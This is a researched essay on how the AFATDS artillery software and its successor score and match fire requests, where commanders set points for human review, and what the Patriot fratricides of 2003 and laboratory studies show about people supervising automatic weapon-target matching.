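AFATDS ranks the requests and finds a suitable weapon for each, using the number of missions each unit already has to avoid overloading any one of them. None of the published steps compares every possible pairing of weapons and targets to find the best overall plan. This resembles the greedy method and has the same weakness, since an early request can take the weapon that a later one needs more. A manager at Raytheon, which developed AFATDS, called it a "rules-based expert system" in *Gunnery Tool Hits the Mark*, an article from the military electronics association AFCEA.

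A full set of guidance includes the 13 categories, up to 96 target types, the desired effect for each, the four weights, the cutoffs, the buffers, and the tables for weapons, units and ammunition. Staffs could store a set as a plan and copy parts of it into new ones. Hester and Mann saw this as a great gain in flexibility, and it would save time, but it also means that current guidance may contain numbers a staff officer chose for a different battle.

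### What the software does without being asked

Hester and Mann use the word "recommend" for two of AFATDS's outputs, the denial of a request that fails the commander's guidance and the method of attack. On its own, the software also scores each request, moves it up or down the queue, checks it against the map, and asks other units for clearance. It then passes the request onward unless the request meets a condition, called an intervention point, that holds it for a person.

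AFATDS's recommendations could work as decisions, because they could take effect without human review. Hester and Mann advised commanders to set an intervention point for all recommended denials if they did not want a computer denying a maneuver commander's request, which implies that people did not always review denials. Attacks could also go through without review. Boutelle and Filak wrote that AFATDS could match weapons to urgent targets such as Scud missiles "in seconds and without human intervention".

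No step in this sequence tests whether the report is true. The filters check a report's age, expected location error and distance from other reports, so a false report can pass all of them. If an observer mistakes a bus for an armored personnel carrier and reports it as one, the software gives it the value of a personnel carrier and looks up the weapon the commander prefers against personnel carriers. The score of 82.5 in the example measures how much the commander would want to hit a tank there, and it does not depend on how certain the observer was.

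The duplication filter can remove evidence. A second observer's report of the same target might confirm the first or cast doubt on it, but AFATDS recommends denying the second report as a duplicate. The build-up filter waits for more reports, but it counts targets, and one mistaken sensor could report several.

Like TACFIRE, AFATDS cannot account for outdated commander's guidance, or for civilians who have moved into a village, unless somebody changes an entry or draws a restriction on the map. On TACFIRE and IFSAS, an operator at each node had a chance to ask about such things, whether or not they did, but on AFATDS the settings determine whether an operator gets that chance.

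### What later versions changed

The best-documented change to the matching process concerns friendly troops. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, users submitted 107 comments on AFATDS, and the developers addressed some of them in quick software updates. According to AFCEA, earlier versions showed a friendly unit only if it contributed directly to fire support. The updates added data from Blue Force Tracking, a system that automatically reports the positions of friendly units. This addresses part of White's complaint about maps, though only for units whose trackers are working. Version 6.4 was to add more automated checks against hitting friendly units and take in data from surveillance radar and drones. Raytheon also rebuilt the interface to resemble ordinary Windows programs. These statements came from Raytheon and the Army's program manager, who gave no figures for how well the new checks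 worked.

The Army is now replacing AFATDS with the Artillery Execution Suite (AXS). Writing for the Army in *AFATDS GETS AN UPGRADE*, Kress and Castillo (2025) said that AFATDS was hard to update because it was built as a single block, and that the Army wanted to cut training from 120 hours to 40 or less. In May 2025, AXS sent a mission to a rocket launcher for a rehearsal without a rocket. The U.S. Army's *Army's developing Artillery Execution Suite completes first end-to-end fires thread* reports that, until then, only AFATDS could send real missions to cannon and rocket launchers. A soldier quoted there found AXS much faster, but found its main screens, including the one for guidance, familiar.

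Walker (2026), in *Army leaders discuss operationalizing NGC2*, reported that by February 2026 an artillery unit in Colorado was using AXS in a live-fire exercise with howitzers. That July the Army announced that it was ready to expand Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the wider network that includes AXS. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) describes NGC2 as replacing separate systems for fires, logistics and airspace and making artificial intelligence available to units at every level.

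These accounts cover speed, screens, training and connections to other systems, but they do not give a new scoring rule or confirm that the 1996 one is still in use. The familiar guidance screen suggests commanders still enter their preferences in advance, but the weights, cutoffs and filters that Hester and Mann described may have changed several times since.

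## Where AFATDS stops for a person, and what units did with that choice

An *intervention point* is a condition set in AFATDS that stops a request for fire at a node until a person reviews it. Requests that meet no such condition continue toward the guns. TACFIRE had stopped every request at every node, but with AFATDS, commanders had to choose before the battle which requests a person would review.

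Hester and Mann gave examples of the conditions a commander might set:

| Condition based on | Example |
|---|---|
| Target type | Requests against medium armor go through without review |
| Mission value | Requests that score below 50 stop |
| Mission type | Requests for illumination shells, or for rounds that the observer will correct, stop |
| Weapon | Requests that AFATDS gives to the mortar platoon go through |
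| Breach of guidance | Requests that break the commander's guidance stop, and the rest go through |

The last condition can be set so that someone reviews every refusal the software recommends. If a commander sets only that option, nobody at the intermediate headquarters has to look at the requests the software accepts.

The mission-value condition sends reviewers the requests that the commander cares about least. In the earlier example with invented scores, the request to fire on the tank that scored 42.5 would stop for review, and the request for the tank that scored 82.5 would not. This makes sense if the reviewers are there to save ammunition, because the commander has already said that high-scoring targets are worth attacking, but it makes less sense if they are there to catch mistakes, because a mistaken report can also score high.

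Odierno and Swingle (1996), in *AFATDS: Digitizing Fighting with Fires*, added that units could set conditions by area of the battlefield and combine conditions, for example to stop low-scoring requests only near a town. Odierno commanded the artillery of the 1st Cavalry Division, the Army's test unit for AFATDS. A reviewer there could let a request continue, deny it, give it to a different weapon such as an aircraft, or ask a higher headquarters for more fire.

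### Why keep headquarters on the route

In 1996 Weaver, an officer at the artillery school, described the commander's choice as deciding "at what point and for what reasons" to have a "man in the loop". Another way to save time was a *quick-fire channel*, a direct link that skips some headquarters. A tank platoon leader could use one to send a digital call for fire to the fire support officer at battalion level. Weaver thought these channels suited a few urgent jobs, such as suppressing an enemy that the leading troops have run into.

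Weaver generally preferred intervention points, because a request that passes through a headquarters without stopping still leaves a record there. A quick-fire channel makes it harder to notice that two observers are calling for fire on the same target. The battalion's fire direction center may send a mission to a battery without knowing it is already busy. Other headquarters also don't know about the attack, which increases the danger to friendly troops. Weaver wrote that intervention points were just as fast as a quick-fire channel, though he gave no timings.

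Weaver's first two reasons are mainly about keeping the computers' data current, and they would hold even if nobody read the screen. The danger to friendly troops is different, because if a scout team has moved without reporting it, a record of the mission at brigade headquarters will protect the team only if someone who knows about the move sees the record in time.

A person at a headquarters can also consider options that are not in the software's tables. In a letter to the magazine that published Weaver's article, Lowry, a warrant officer who planned attacks on enemy artillery, proposed sending radar reports of enemy mortars first to the infantry brigade's fire support officer. In a peacekeeping operation, he wrote, sending a nearby infantry platoon after the mortar might be faster and more appropriate than shelling it. The AFATDS preference table has no entry for infantry, so the software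 could not have recommended the platoon. Under Lowry's proposal, the artillery battalion would get a copy of each report so that it could follow events and start planning during the decision.

White, the former National Training Center trainer who wrote about clearance of fires, and Weaver disagreed about one use of radar. A *critical friendly zone* is an area around troops or equipment that a commander especially wants to protect. When a radar calculates that an incoming shell will land in the zone, it sends an urgent request to attack the gun that fired it. Weaver called this a good use for a quick-fire channel. White said nobody should clear these fires in advance, because the enemy gun could be anywhere, so nobody could have checked that spot for friendly troops.

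White would allow advance clearance for radar detections inside a zone that the staff had drawn over an expected enemy artillery position and told everyone about. He would also allow it for a planned target with a definite trigger and a specific enemy. In both cases the maneuver commander had to accept the risk personally and could not leave the decision to the fire support officer. Weaver agreed that somebody must clear every mission, however few headquarters it passes through, but he left units to work out the procedures.

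### The missile launcher in 1995

Hughes (1995), in *Joint Targeting with the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS)*, described step by step how a typical but hypothetical request stops for people. Hughes was an Army major at a center that worked on procedures for several armed services, and AFATDS had only just finished its operational test.

1. An intelligence source finds an enemy surface-to-surface missile launcher, and the report reaches AFATDS at a corps headquarters.
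2. AFATDS finds the target on the high-payoff target list and pairs it with a weapon. It then checks the map and finds that the attacking missile would cross an air corridor, which Army liaison officers at the air operations center have entered.
3. The operator at corps sees an amber warning and approves the mission. AFATDS sends a message to the liaison officers.
4. The target appears on the liaison officers' screen with a handshake icon. One of them clicks the icon and approves or denies the request.
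5. If the officer approves, AFATDS sends the mission to the firing unit.

Hughes wrote that in the "optimum system" the corps operator would have no part in this, and that the designers had planned AFATDS to work that way. The officer at the air operations center would then make the only human decision between the intelligence report and the firing unit, which was whether aircraft would be in the way. Hughes did not assign the officer to check that the target was a launcher. The officer was involved only because the missile would cross a corridor. If the launcher had been a few kilometres to one side, the request could have gone to the firing unit without anyone at either headquarters reviewing it.

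A few months later, Boutelle and Filak promised that AFATDS could match weapons to Scud missiles without human intervention, but they presented this as an option. A commander could instead approve every mission centrally, or let only those that met certain criteria go forward automatically.

In the test, AFATDS processed missions in 10 to 50 percent of the time allowed by training standards, but that figure excludes the time the guns need. Ralston and Lusher, two artillery officers who had served in Germany, gave a planning example in which the call for fire and processing take 10 minutes and firing takes another five, so a unit can attack four targets in an hour. If the call for fire and processing took one to five minutes instead, each attack would take six to 10 minutes, and the unit could attack six to 10 targets in an hour.

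That would be a large gain, but Boutelle and Filak did not report which intervention points the operators had set during the tests. A request that stops at an intervention point waits until a person acts on it, so the same software could produce very different times depending on the settings.

### When the person looks at the wrong map

The best figures on what happens when people review requests come from the National Training Center. Besides White's average of seven simulated friendly-fire incidents per brigade visit, an average of about 25 other artillery missions landed within 500 metres of friendly soldiers without hitting any of them.

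The figures show that routing a mission through a person is not enough to protect friendly troops. They do not measure how well AFATDS worked, because these brigades mostly cleared fires from situation maps with stickers on them. In the most common procedure, the person only checked the map. In another, the battalion's fire support officer asked the observer whether the target was definitely the enemy, and took a "yes" as clearance. The observer could be right about the target and still not know about a friendly patrol 200 metres behind it.

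White's remedy was a radio drill in which the brigade calls the battalion responsible for the area on two radio networks at once and asks for clearance on the map reference. The battalion asks its companies the same question, and the answer comes back up the same way. White claimed that this takes "surprisingly little time" if units practise it.

An intervention point can make a request wait long enough for this drill, but the officer who receives the request can also just glance at the AFATDS map and click to approve it. Odierno and Swingle, who were enthusiastic about AFATDS, warned against this and told fire support officers to keep checking with their maneuver commanders, because the map showed older positions for units without AFATDS terminals than for units with them.

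### What two divisions chose

The U.S. Army has published little about how units set their intervention points. Officers from two divisions described their general approach but did not report how many requests stopped, how long they waited, or how often a reviewer changed anything.

In the 1st Cavalry Division, every call for fire went through the fire support cell that controlled the firing unit. Officers in the cell could set AFATDS to send high-priority missions straight to the fire direction center and stop the others for review. Odierno and Swingle wrote that AFATDS "is not an automated decision maker", which fairly described how they wanted officers to use it, but the cell decided on the missions that went straight through in advance, when it chose the settings.

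The division handled its biggest attacks differently. LaPorte and Odierno described a procedure called Red Team Rain, which massed the division's artillery on a large enemy force. The target had to be stationary and a threat to the division's mission, and a brigade commander had to request the attack by voice on the division's command radio network. Because these attacks used a great deal of artillery and could disrupt other plans, the division restricted *engagement authority*, the right to order an attack, with a rule that only the commanding general or one of the deputies could approve the request over the radio. The division used the procedure 13 times in a computer-simulated exercise.

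The 4th Infantry Division went furthest toward automatic attack, and did so against enemy artillery. *Reactive Targeting*, Moran and Swayne's 2001 article in *Field Artillery*, describes how the division connected AFATDS to its Firefinder radars. A Firefinder tracks a shell in flight and calculates where it came from and where it will land. AFATDS checked each detection against the fire support coordination measures and the attack guidance. If the enemy weapon was on the high-payoff target list, AFATDS sent the mission directly to a firing unit "without user intervention". Moran and Swayne acknowledged that this meant the division decided clearance of fires in advance.

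White had wanted advance clearance only for small zones over expected enemy positions. The 4th Infantry Division extended it to everything beyond its coordinated fire line by drawing one large radar zone there, with a three-kilometre buffer. The buffer protected troops just behind the line from the division's own rockets, but scouts ahead of it depended on someone drawing a no-fire area around them and moving it when they moved.

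Moran and Swayne also printed part of the division's attack guidance, a rare example of the numbers a unit intended to use. The category of enemy artillery had a value of 96, and the ten kinds of equipment in it, from heavy rocket launchers to a radar, had values from 100 down to 91. If the scoring rule of 1996 still applied, their scores for target type ran from 98 to 93.5. The staff had ranked the targets, but the scores were so close that a threshold on mission value would usually stop all ten kinds or none of them. The staff could therefore do little with a threshold to separate the targets that deserved a second look.

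A radar detection is in some ways better evidence than an observer's report, since a shell in the air must have been fired from somewhere, but the position can still be wrong. Firefinder had a setting that combined all detections within a 238-metre radius into one point, to keep its memory from filling up. Moran and Swayne warned that this could produce a target more than 200 metres from any real gun. The division's guidance allowed an error of 50 metres for most enemy artillery. If a radar operator left the setting on, the guns could therefore fire at an empty field or at something other than enemy artillery, and these procedures did not require anyone between the radar and the firing unit to check the target.

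Moran tried out the procedures at the National Training Center in April 2001. He and Swayne did not report how many automatic missions the division fired there, or how many hit their intended targets.

Other units were evidently not this fast. In the same issue, Stricklin, the general in charge of the artillery school, complained that AFATDS still sent calls for fire through the company, battalion and brigade fire support cells one after another. He called this an "archaic digital architecture" inherited from TACFIRE. He wrote that in theory a call should pass through at the speed of electricity, "but it does not". He did not say how much of the delay came from people reviewing requests and how much from radios and computers. He planned to send each call to the firing unit first, so that it could prepare while AFATDS checked the commander's guidance and requested clearance.

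AFATDS let urgent requests for air support go ahead unless an officer objected. According to Williams, who worked on the software's requirements, each headquarters on the route received a copy of the request while the request itself kept moving, and an officer who saw a problem could send back "Denied". This is faster than waiting for approval, but the request also goes ahead if the officer is asleep, busy or cut off from the network.

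### Iraq, 2003

The Third Infantry Division, which led the Army's advance on Baghdad, called AFATDS "battle worthy" in its after-action report. Digital links between battalions and their batteries worked well, but links between battalions and higher headquarters were a problem because the division moved so far and so fast. Its ordinary radios reached 20 to 25 kilometres, and at one point two of its brigades were about 270 kilometres apart. New satellite radios could carry voice over that distance but not the digital traffic. The division's artillery headquarters also had to switch off its AFATDS computers every time it moved.

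Staff at a brigade intervention point can't review a request that never reaches the brigade's computer. When units were moving, whether a request got through depended on who could hear whom on the radio. AFCEA reported that the developers had addressed 15 of the users' 107 comments in software that reached forces in Iraq before July 2003. The developers' wider list of improvements, some of them still to come, included links to satellite and long-range radio.

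The lines on the map also fell behind the division, which covered 350 kilometres in 48 hours. Higher headquarters moved the *fire support coordination line*, which affects where aircraft can attack without the ground commander's approval, on the schedule of the daily air plan. This was too slow, and twice the division's own coordinated fire line ended up beyond it. The division wrote that this could easily have caused friendly fire.

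Iraqi forces often put their guns and mortars next to schools, mosques, hospitals and homes. When a radar detected one of these weapons, the staff at the division's tactical command post compared its position with a list of protected sites, then with overhead imagery. If the weapon was in a town or within 500 metres of a protected site, they checked where its shells were landing. If the shells were landing on or near troops, the staff consulted a military lawyer about the response. If the response was likely to cause serious civilian damage, they asked corps headquarters for approval. They plotted the positions in a separate planning program, not in AFATDS.

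This was almost the opposite of the 4th Infantry Division's arrangement two years earlier, although both were for attacking enemy artillery that a radar had found. Moran and Swayne's settings suited open ground where the only concerns were military units, which the division could mark on a map beforehand. In an Iraqi town, whether to fire back depended on which building the mortar was next to and whether its shells were hitting anyone.

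The checks were slow at first, and the division found two ways to save time. First, the artillery staff skipped a headquarters and cleared missions directly with the brigade responsible for the ground, which saved a few minutes each time. Second, the division sent every mission to the rocket launchers before it was cleared, marked "at my command", so that the crews could prepare but not fire. The artillery headquarters then only had to say "fire" when clearance came, or end the mission if it was denied. The division estimated that this second change saved at least five minutes per engagement.

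Sending missions ahead saved that time because the launcher crews worked while the staff decided. The lawyer, the imagery and the corps approval could all stay in place as checks. The method resembles what Stricklin had proposed, but it was safer if the radio failed or the staff forgot about the mission. In either case the launchers would hold their fire, whereas an urgent air request in AFATDS would have gone ahead.

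### Falling back on voice

By the time Nemec and Caldwell (2021) wrote *National Training Center Observations on How to Improve the Employment and Effectiveness*, an article on digital calls for fire, observers had the equipment to take a target's position from a digital map and send it as text. In principle, the request then passed almost instantly through the intervention points and map checks at each headquarters and reached the guns as a fire order. But Nemec and Caldwell, who trained visiting brigades at the National Training Center, saw units struggle to keep a digital link between the observers and the guns, and "immediately default" to voice. Units did this especially when the fighting was intense and time was short, which is when the digital route should have helped most.

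They blamed training, maintenance and leadership more than the software. A fire support vehicle counted as ready for combat if its chassis worked, even if its targeting sensor and computer were broken, so commanders had no bad report to respond to. Some units tested their digital radios without disconnecting the local computer network. The test messages went through by cable, so the units didn't discover that the radios were not working until they were in the desert. New soldiers learned to call for fire with a map, a compass and a voice radio, and to go back to these when the digital equipment failed. If their leaders let them go back too early, they never learned to fix the equipment and concluded that it was useless.

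Nemec and Caldwell recommended a six-week training program that starts with every computer in the same parking lot and gradually moves them apart. They did not count how often units gave up on the digital link.

The return to voice changes who reviews a request. A spoken call for fire goes to a person who repeats it back and at some point types it into a computer. That person may ask a question or notice that the map reference is on top of a friendly platoon. But the commander did not choose that person, and nobody set a condition for which calls should be reviewed. The commander may have decided that tank sightings should go straight to the guns, yet every sighting reported by voice still stops at whoever answers the radio.

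### Faster matching and slow copying

If its promoters were right, AFATDS had been choosing weapons in seconds since the 1990s. Much of the remaining delay came from getting targets into the system. In 1996 Rigby, then head of the artillery school, admitted that AFATDS could exchange only limited data with the Army's other command systems, including the one for intelligence, and expected later versions to fix this. In Iraq in 2003, the Third Infantry Division's artillery headquarters had to monitor twelve information systems at various times. It tracked enemy artillery on one, tracked friendly positions on another, and sent missions through AFATDS. The division asked for something like Microsoft Office, in which separate programs work together.

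Andreasen (2026), writing for the Modern War Institute, described much the same problem after three decades of upgrades. A drone crew sees a target on its video screen, reports the map reference by voice or chat, and sends a screenshot to a headquarters. Someone there may enter the target into the command post's shared map, and someone else may develop it further in an intelligence system. Then a soldier types it into AFATDS. Some of these systems are on separate networks, and if the target goes onto a classified one, the company commander or the drone crew may no longer be able to see it. Soldiers fill the gaps with phone calls, chat rooms and spreadsheets.

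Andreasen is an Army helicopter pilot who spent six months with the U.S. mission supporting Ukraine. He wants the Army to license Delta, Ukraine's shared battlefield map, so he had a reason to stress the faults of the American systems. He gave no timings or error rates for them. But his description fits the earlier complaints from Rigby and the Third Infantry Division, who were not promoting a foreign rival.

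Because of this retyping, several people handle a target before AFATDS scores it, and most of them are there to copy it correctly. A soldier moving a map reference from a chat window into AFATDS may not have seen the video, and may lack the authority or time to question the target. The soldier can also swap two digits by mistake, or the vehicle can drive away during the typing. The target decay time in AFATDS helps with that delay only if someone has entered the time of the original sighting rather than the time of the last message.

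If Next Generation Command and Control, the Army's new network, works as planned, it will remove much of the copying, along with the unplanned stops where somebody might have noticed a mistake. Commanders will then have to choose which requests still stop for a person, as Weaver expected in 1996.

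## Patriot in 2003 and experiments on people supervising automatic matching

Stopping a request so that a person can review it helps only if that person can tell a good match from a bad one in the time available. The U.S. Army learned how hard this can be with Patriot, an air-defense system whose software both identifies targets and matches missiles to them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. Investigators later established much of what the Patriot crews saw on their screens and what they could have checked.

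### From a radar track to a launch

According to *Patriot*, a guide by the think tank CSIS, a Patriot battery typically has a radar, several launchers and an engagement control station. When the radar detects an object, the software starts a *track*, a running record of the object's position and movement. It then classifies the track, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an *anti-radiation missile*, which homes in on radar signals and so threatens the battery.

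The classification depends partly on how the object flies and partly on *identification friend or foe* (IFF). The battery transmits a coded signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft automatically sends back the correct reply. If that equipment has failed, the battery receives no reply, just as it would from a missile.

If several missiles arrive together, the software also has to rank them and assign launchers, which is a small version of the weapon-target assignment problem. The public findings about 2003 do not include the ranking rule. The rule probably made little difference in the two shootdowns, because each crew faced a single supposed missile. In the formula from the 1950s, a friendly aircraft would need a negative value, since destroying it is a loss. A better choice of launcher could not have helped once the software had labeled an aircraft as a missile.

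*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that in semi-automatic mode a Patriot battery fires only when a person orders the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot on and off since the late 1970s.

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there during a nuclear war would have been hostile. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement once it had begun. The Army first instructed crews not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles flew too fast for a person to manage each step of an engagement, so Patriot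 crews switched to automatic. Hawley thought the Army came home overconfident and kept relying on the automatic mode.

### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, describes what happened as the pilot began to descend. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they launched, which their rules of engagement allowed in self-defense.

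In principle, the crew had several ways to discover the mistake:

| Possible check | Why it did not help |
|---|---|
| Encrypted IFF | The battery's equipment worked, but the Tornado's had a fault, probably in its power supply |
| Unencrypted IFF, used by all coalition aircraft in Iraq | The battery had no codes loaded |
| The wider air picture from battalion headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so contact went through a radio relay at a neighboring battery |
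| Waiting | The software would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed, but the Army trained crews to engage early |

The unencrypted codes might not have saved the Tornado, since a power failure could have stopped both kinds of reply. The inquiry concluded only that their absence made the accident more likely. The fault probably triggered no warning in the cockpit, so the crew could not have warned anyone.

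The software applied its criteria as written, but they were very broad. Its designers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado descending toward its base fitted them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have covered only the threat known to exist in Iraq. AFATDS has a similar problem, because a commander's settings from one battle can carry over into another, but Patriot's settings determined how the system classified the target.

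Hawley attributes both shootdowns to reliance on automatic mode. According to the British summary, however, the crew decided to launch. If that is right, requiring a human order would not by itself have saved the Tornado, because a person who saw only the missile symbol and that no reply had come had good reason to give the order.

The two governments explained the accident differently. U.S. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's IFF equipment, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the equipment had failed but listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot's criteria, rules, training, procedures and isolation from other units. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause. Central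 Command found no negligence by the crew, and according to the British summary, the crew followed their rules.

### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before the system fired again. Hawley writes that they had batteries put their launchers on standby, which prevented a launch even though the software stayed in automatic mode.

On April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 near Karbala, Iraq, on his way back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which summarizes Central Command's findings, one Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to a command center, which marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also reported a missile and concluded that it and the troops it was defending were the target. Each report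 made the other units more confident that the track was a missile.

The Post reported that the command center then ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's version, the tactical director, the officer in charge there, said "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Hawley thought the tactical director either didn't know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

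*Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial rewrite of a news story on NBC News Clone, quotes the official summary as describing an order, given in violation of procedure, to bring the battery "to launch status". The source is weak, but an order in those words fits Hawley's account better than a direct order to fire would.

Hawley also disputed Central Command's finding that the operators had mistaken White's aircraft for a missile. Hawley wrote that radar interference had created a false missile track where there was nothing. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor's own seeker searched for the missile and found the F/A-18. If Hawley was right, better recognition of aircraft would not have been enough to prevent the launch.

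Both kinds of error seem to have occurred during the war. CBS-11 News (2004) reported that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles. A press account in the AI Incident Database quotes its reporter Robert Riggs, who had accompanied a battery, as saying that some tracks matched no real object. Riggs was in a command post when a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!"

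The agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed. If each made a false report once in a thousand cases, for unrelated reasons, both would be wrong together once in a million. But if the same interference or software flaw misled both, the second report would add almost no evidence. The public summary did not explain why the operators were wrong, so the command center's confidence may have rested on two reports produced by the same error.

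White's father, who had spoken to Navy officials, said the missiles destroyed the aircraft less than 10 seconds after White saw them launch. An Army board nevertheless recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement. Hawley considered this hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command later said no disciplinary action was warranted.

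### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's whole record in the war and considered the missile defense a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas, with eight successes and one probable success, and none did any damage.

Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for every missile engaged. In those conditions, even very reliable software produces many false alarms. At a hypothetical error rate of one friendly sortie in 10,000 mistaken for a missile, software that recognized all nine missiles would produce about four false alarms, and roughly three of every 10 missile symbols would be wrong. At one in 1,000, it would produce 41 false alarms, and more than 80 percent of the symbols would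 be wrong, even though the software classified 99.9 percent of friendly flights correctly. Hawley counted 11 actual engagements in the war, including the two against friendly aircraft.

The Defense Science Board identified three main shortfalls:

- **Encrypted IFF performed very poorly.** Training exercises had already shown this, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
- **Air-defense systems did not share information well.** A battery could be "very much alone", with a weak link even to its own battalion.
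- **Patriot's operation was "largely automatic".** This would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

To address the last of these, the board recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. It also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft. A corridor would protect a pilot even if the IFF equipment failed and the crew trusted the wrong symbol, as long as the battery had its location.

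### Why the crews trusted the software

Hawley's explanation is that the Army gave crews the job of supervising the software without preparing them for it. After 1991 it reduced their experience and training. Exercises were mostly set drills, which taught crews to carry out an engagement quickly but gave them little practice in judging whether the software was right, for example in recognizing a false track.

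Supervising an automatic system is also hard because people are poor at watching a screen for hours when almost nothing happens, and slow to work out what is going on when something does. Major General Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate, described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

Hawley had warned the Army about all this in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he had a reason to see the shootdowns as proof he was right. But other investigators reached similar conclusions. An Army board criticized the set drills, and the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board found that the Army had trained crews to trust the system.

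Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to accept a computer's answer and overlook evidence against it. The Tornado shootdown is not a clear case, because the Patriot crew had almost no contrary evidence to overlook. A more skeptical crew might have waited, but waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. Training crews to be skeptical would not have given them the missing codes or the link to battalion.

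After Patriot shot down an F/A-18, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to engage, even in self-defense, and required its specific approval for each shot. Hawley thought this effectively removed Patriot from the war, since a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to request approval. No more ballistic missiles arrived, so the restriction was never tested against one. Hawley still thought automation was necessary against large salvos, when an operator who intervened too much could also cause a failure.

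The Army later added similar incidents to its training and taught operators to question the software's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not lengthened training substantially and that the same kinds of mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

### The *Gettysburg*, 2024

More recently, a ship's crew also mistook friendly jets for missiles. On December 22, 2024, the U.S. cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. Another missile missed a second jet by about 30 metres, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

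Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that somebody called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy's investigators found that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. Because even a plain warning did not produce a prompt order, the incident is recent evidence against relying on a person's power to stop an attack. It isn't necessarily an example of automation bias, since people can also freeze or misunderstand what is happening.

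### Experiments with Tomahawk planners

Laboratory studies can isolate some of the causes that investigators find acting together. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Cummings, Bruni and others studied people planning strikes with Tomahawk cruise missiles. The planner must match a list of missions with a list of missiles aboard ships. Some requirements are absolute, such as the right warhead, while others are preferences.

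The researchers tested three designs with 20 U.S. Navy personnel. In the manual design, planners made the matches themselves from tables of data, with basic help such as sorting and warnings about incompatible pairs. The shared design added a button that generated a plan using criteria the planners chose and ranked, and they could then edit the plan. The third design showed only graphical summaries and offered fewer criteria, so planners depended more on the software's search.

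Overall performance did not differ significantly between the manual and shared designs (p = 0.119). It was significantly worse with the third design than with the manual design (p = 0.011) or the shared design (p = 0.031). A person made the final decision in all three, but the designs differed in how much that person contributed to the plan before approving it. The third design also replaced tables with graphics, which may have caused some of the difference in performance.

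Cummings and Bruni (2010) concluded in *Human-Automation Collaboration in Complex Multivariate Resource Allocation Decision Support Systems* that no design was clearly best across all their measures. They advised weighing performance against other considerations, such as the operator's workload.

Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, tested what happens when planners have to hurry. They analyzed results from 16 people, mostly MIT students, who each completed two five-minute tasks. In one task, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the missions' order of priority, leaving participants 90 seconds to revise the plan.

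Under this pressure, participants had twice the odds of using the automatic planner more often (95 percent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Doubling the odds would raise a 50 percent chance to 67 percent. Performance did not change significantly, perhaps because the software made up for the lost time or because the pressure was too mild to matter.

The best score in the hurried task came from a participant who trusted the planning software, used it after the new orders arrived, and then changed two missile assignments by hand. Other participants refused to use it because they expected to do better themselves, and the new orders seemed to the researchers to disrupt these people most. Several participants said afterward that they should have used it but had been under too much pressure to think of it.

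The automatic planner's answers were often less than ideal, but they never broke an absolute requirement. The experiment therefore measured how often people used the software, but could not test whether they would notice a forbidden match. The Patriot crews had needed to notice that more serious kind of error.

### What an operator needs to know

In *Applying Cognitive Work Analysis to Time Critical Targeting Functionality* (2004), Means, Darling and Perron of the research organization MITRE studied a job closer to a fire mission. They worked out what people in an air operations center must know to attack a target that may soon disappear. They broke the job into decisions and had three experts rate the information needed for each one.

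For choosing an aircraft or other weapon platform, the experts rated no-strike zones and the target's location highest and the best munition for the target lowest. For choosing the munition, they rated what the platforms were already carrying highest. They rated the probability of a kill low, which surprised the researchers. That probability is one of the two main inputs to the weapon-target assignment formula. To judge the danger to other people, the experts wanted to know where special operations forces were, where the target was, and how accurate that location was.

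Means and colleagues acknowledged that three experts are too few to establish a reliable ranking. Still, much of what these experts rated highest concerned the target's surroundings and whether a weapon could reach the target. An operator who sees only a recommended weapon and its chance of success does not have the information to reject the match for those reasons.

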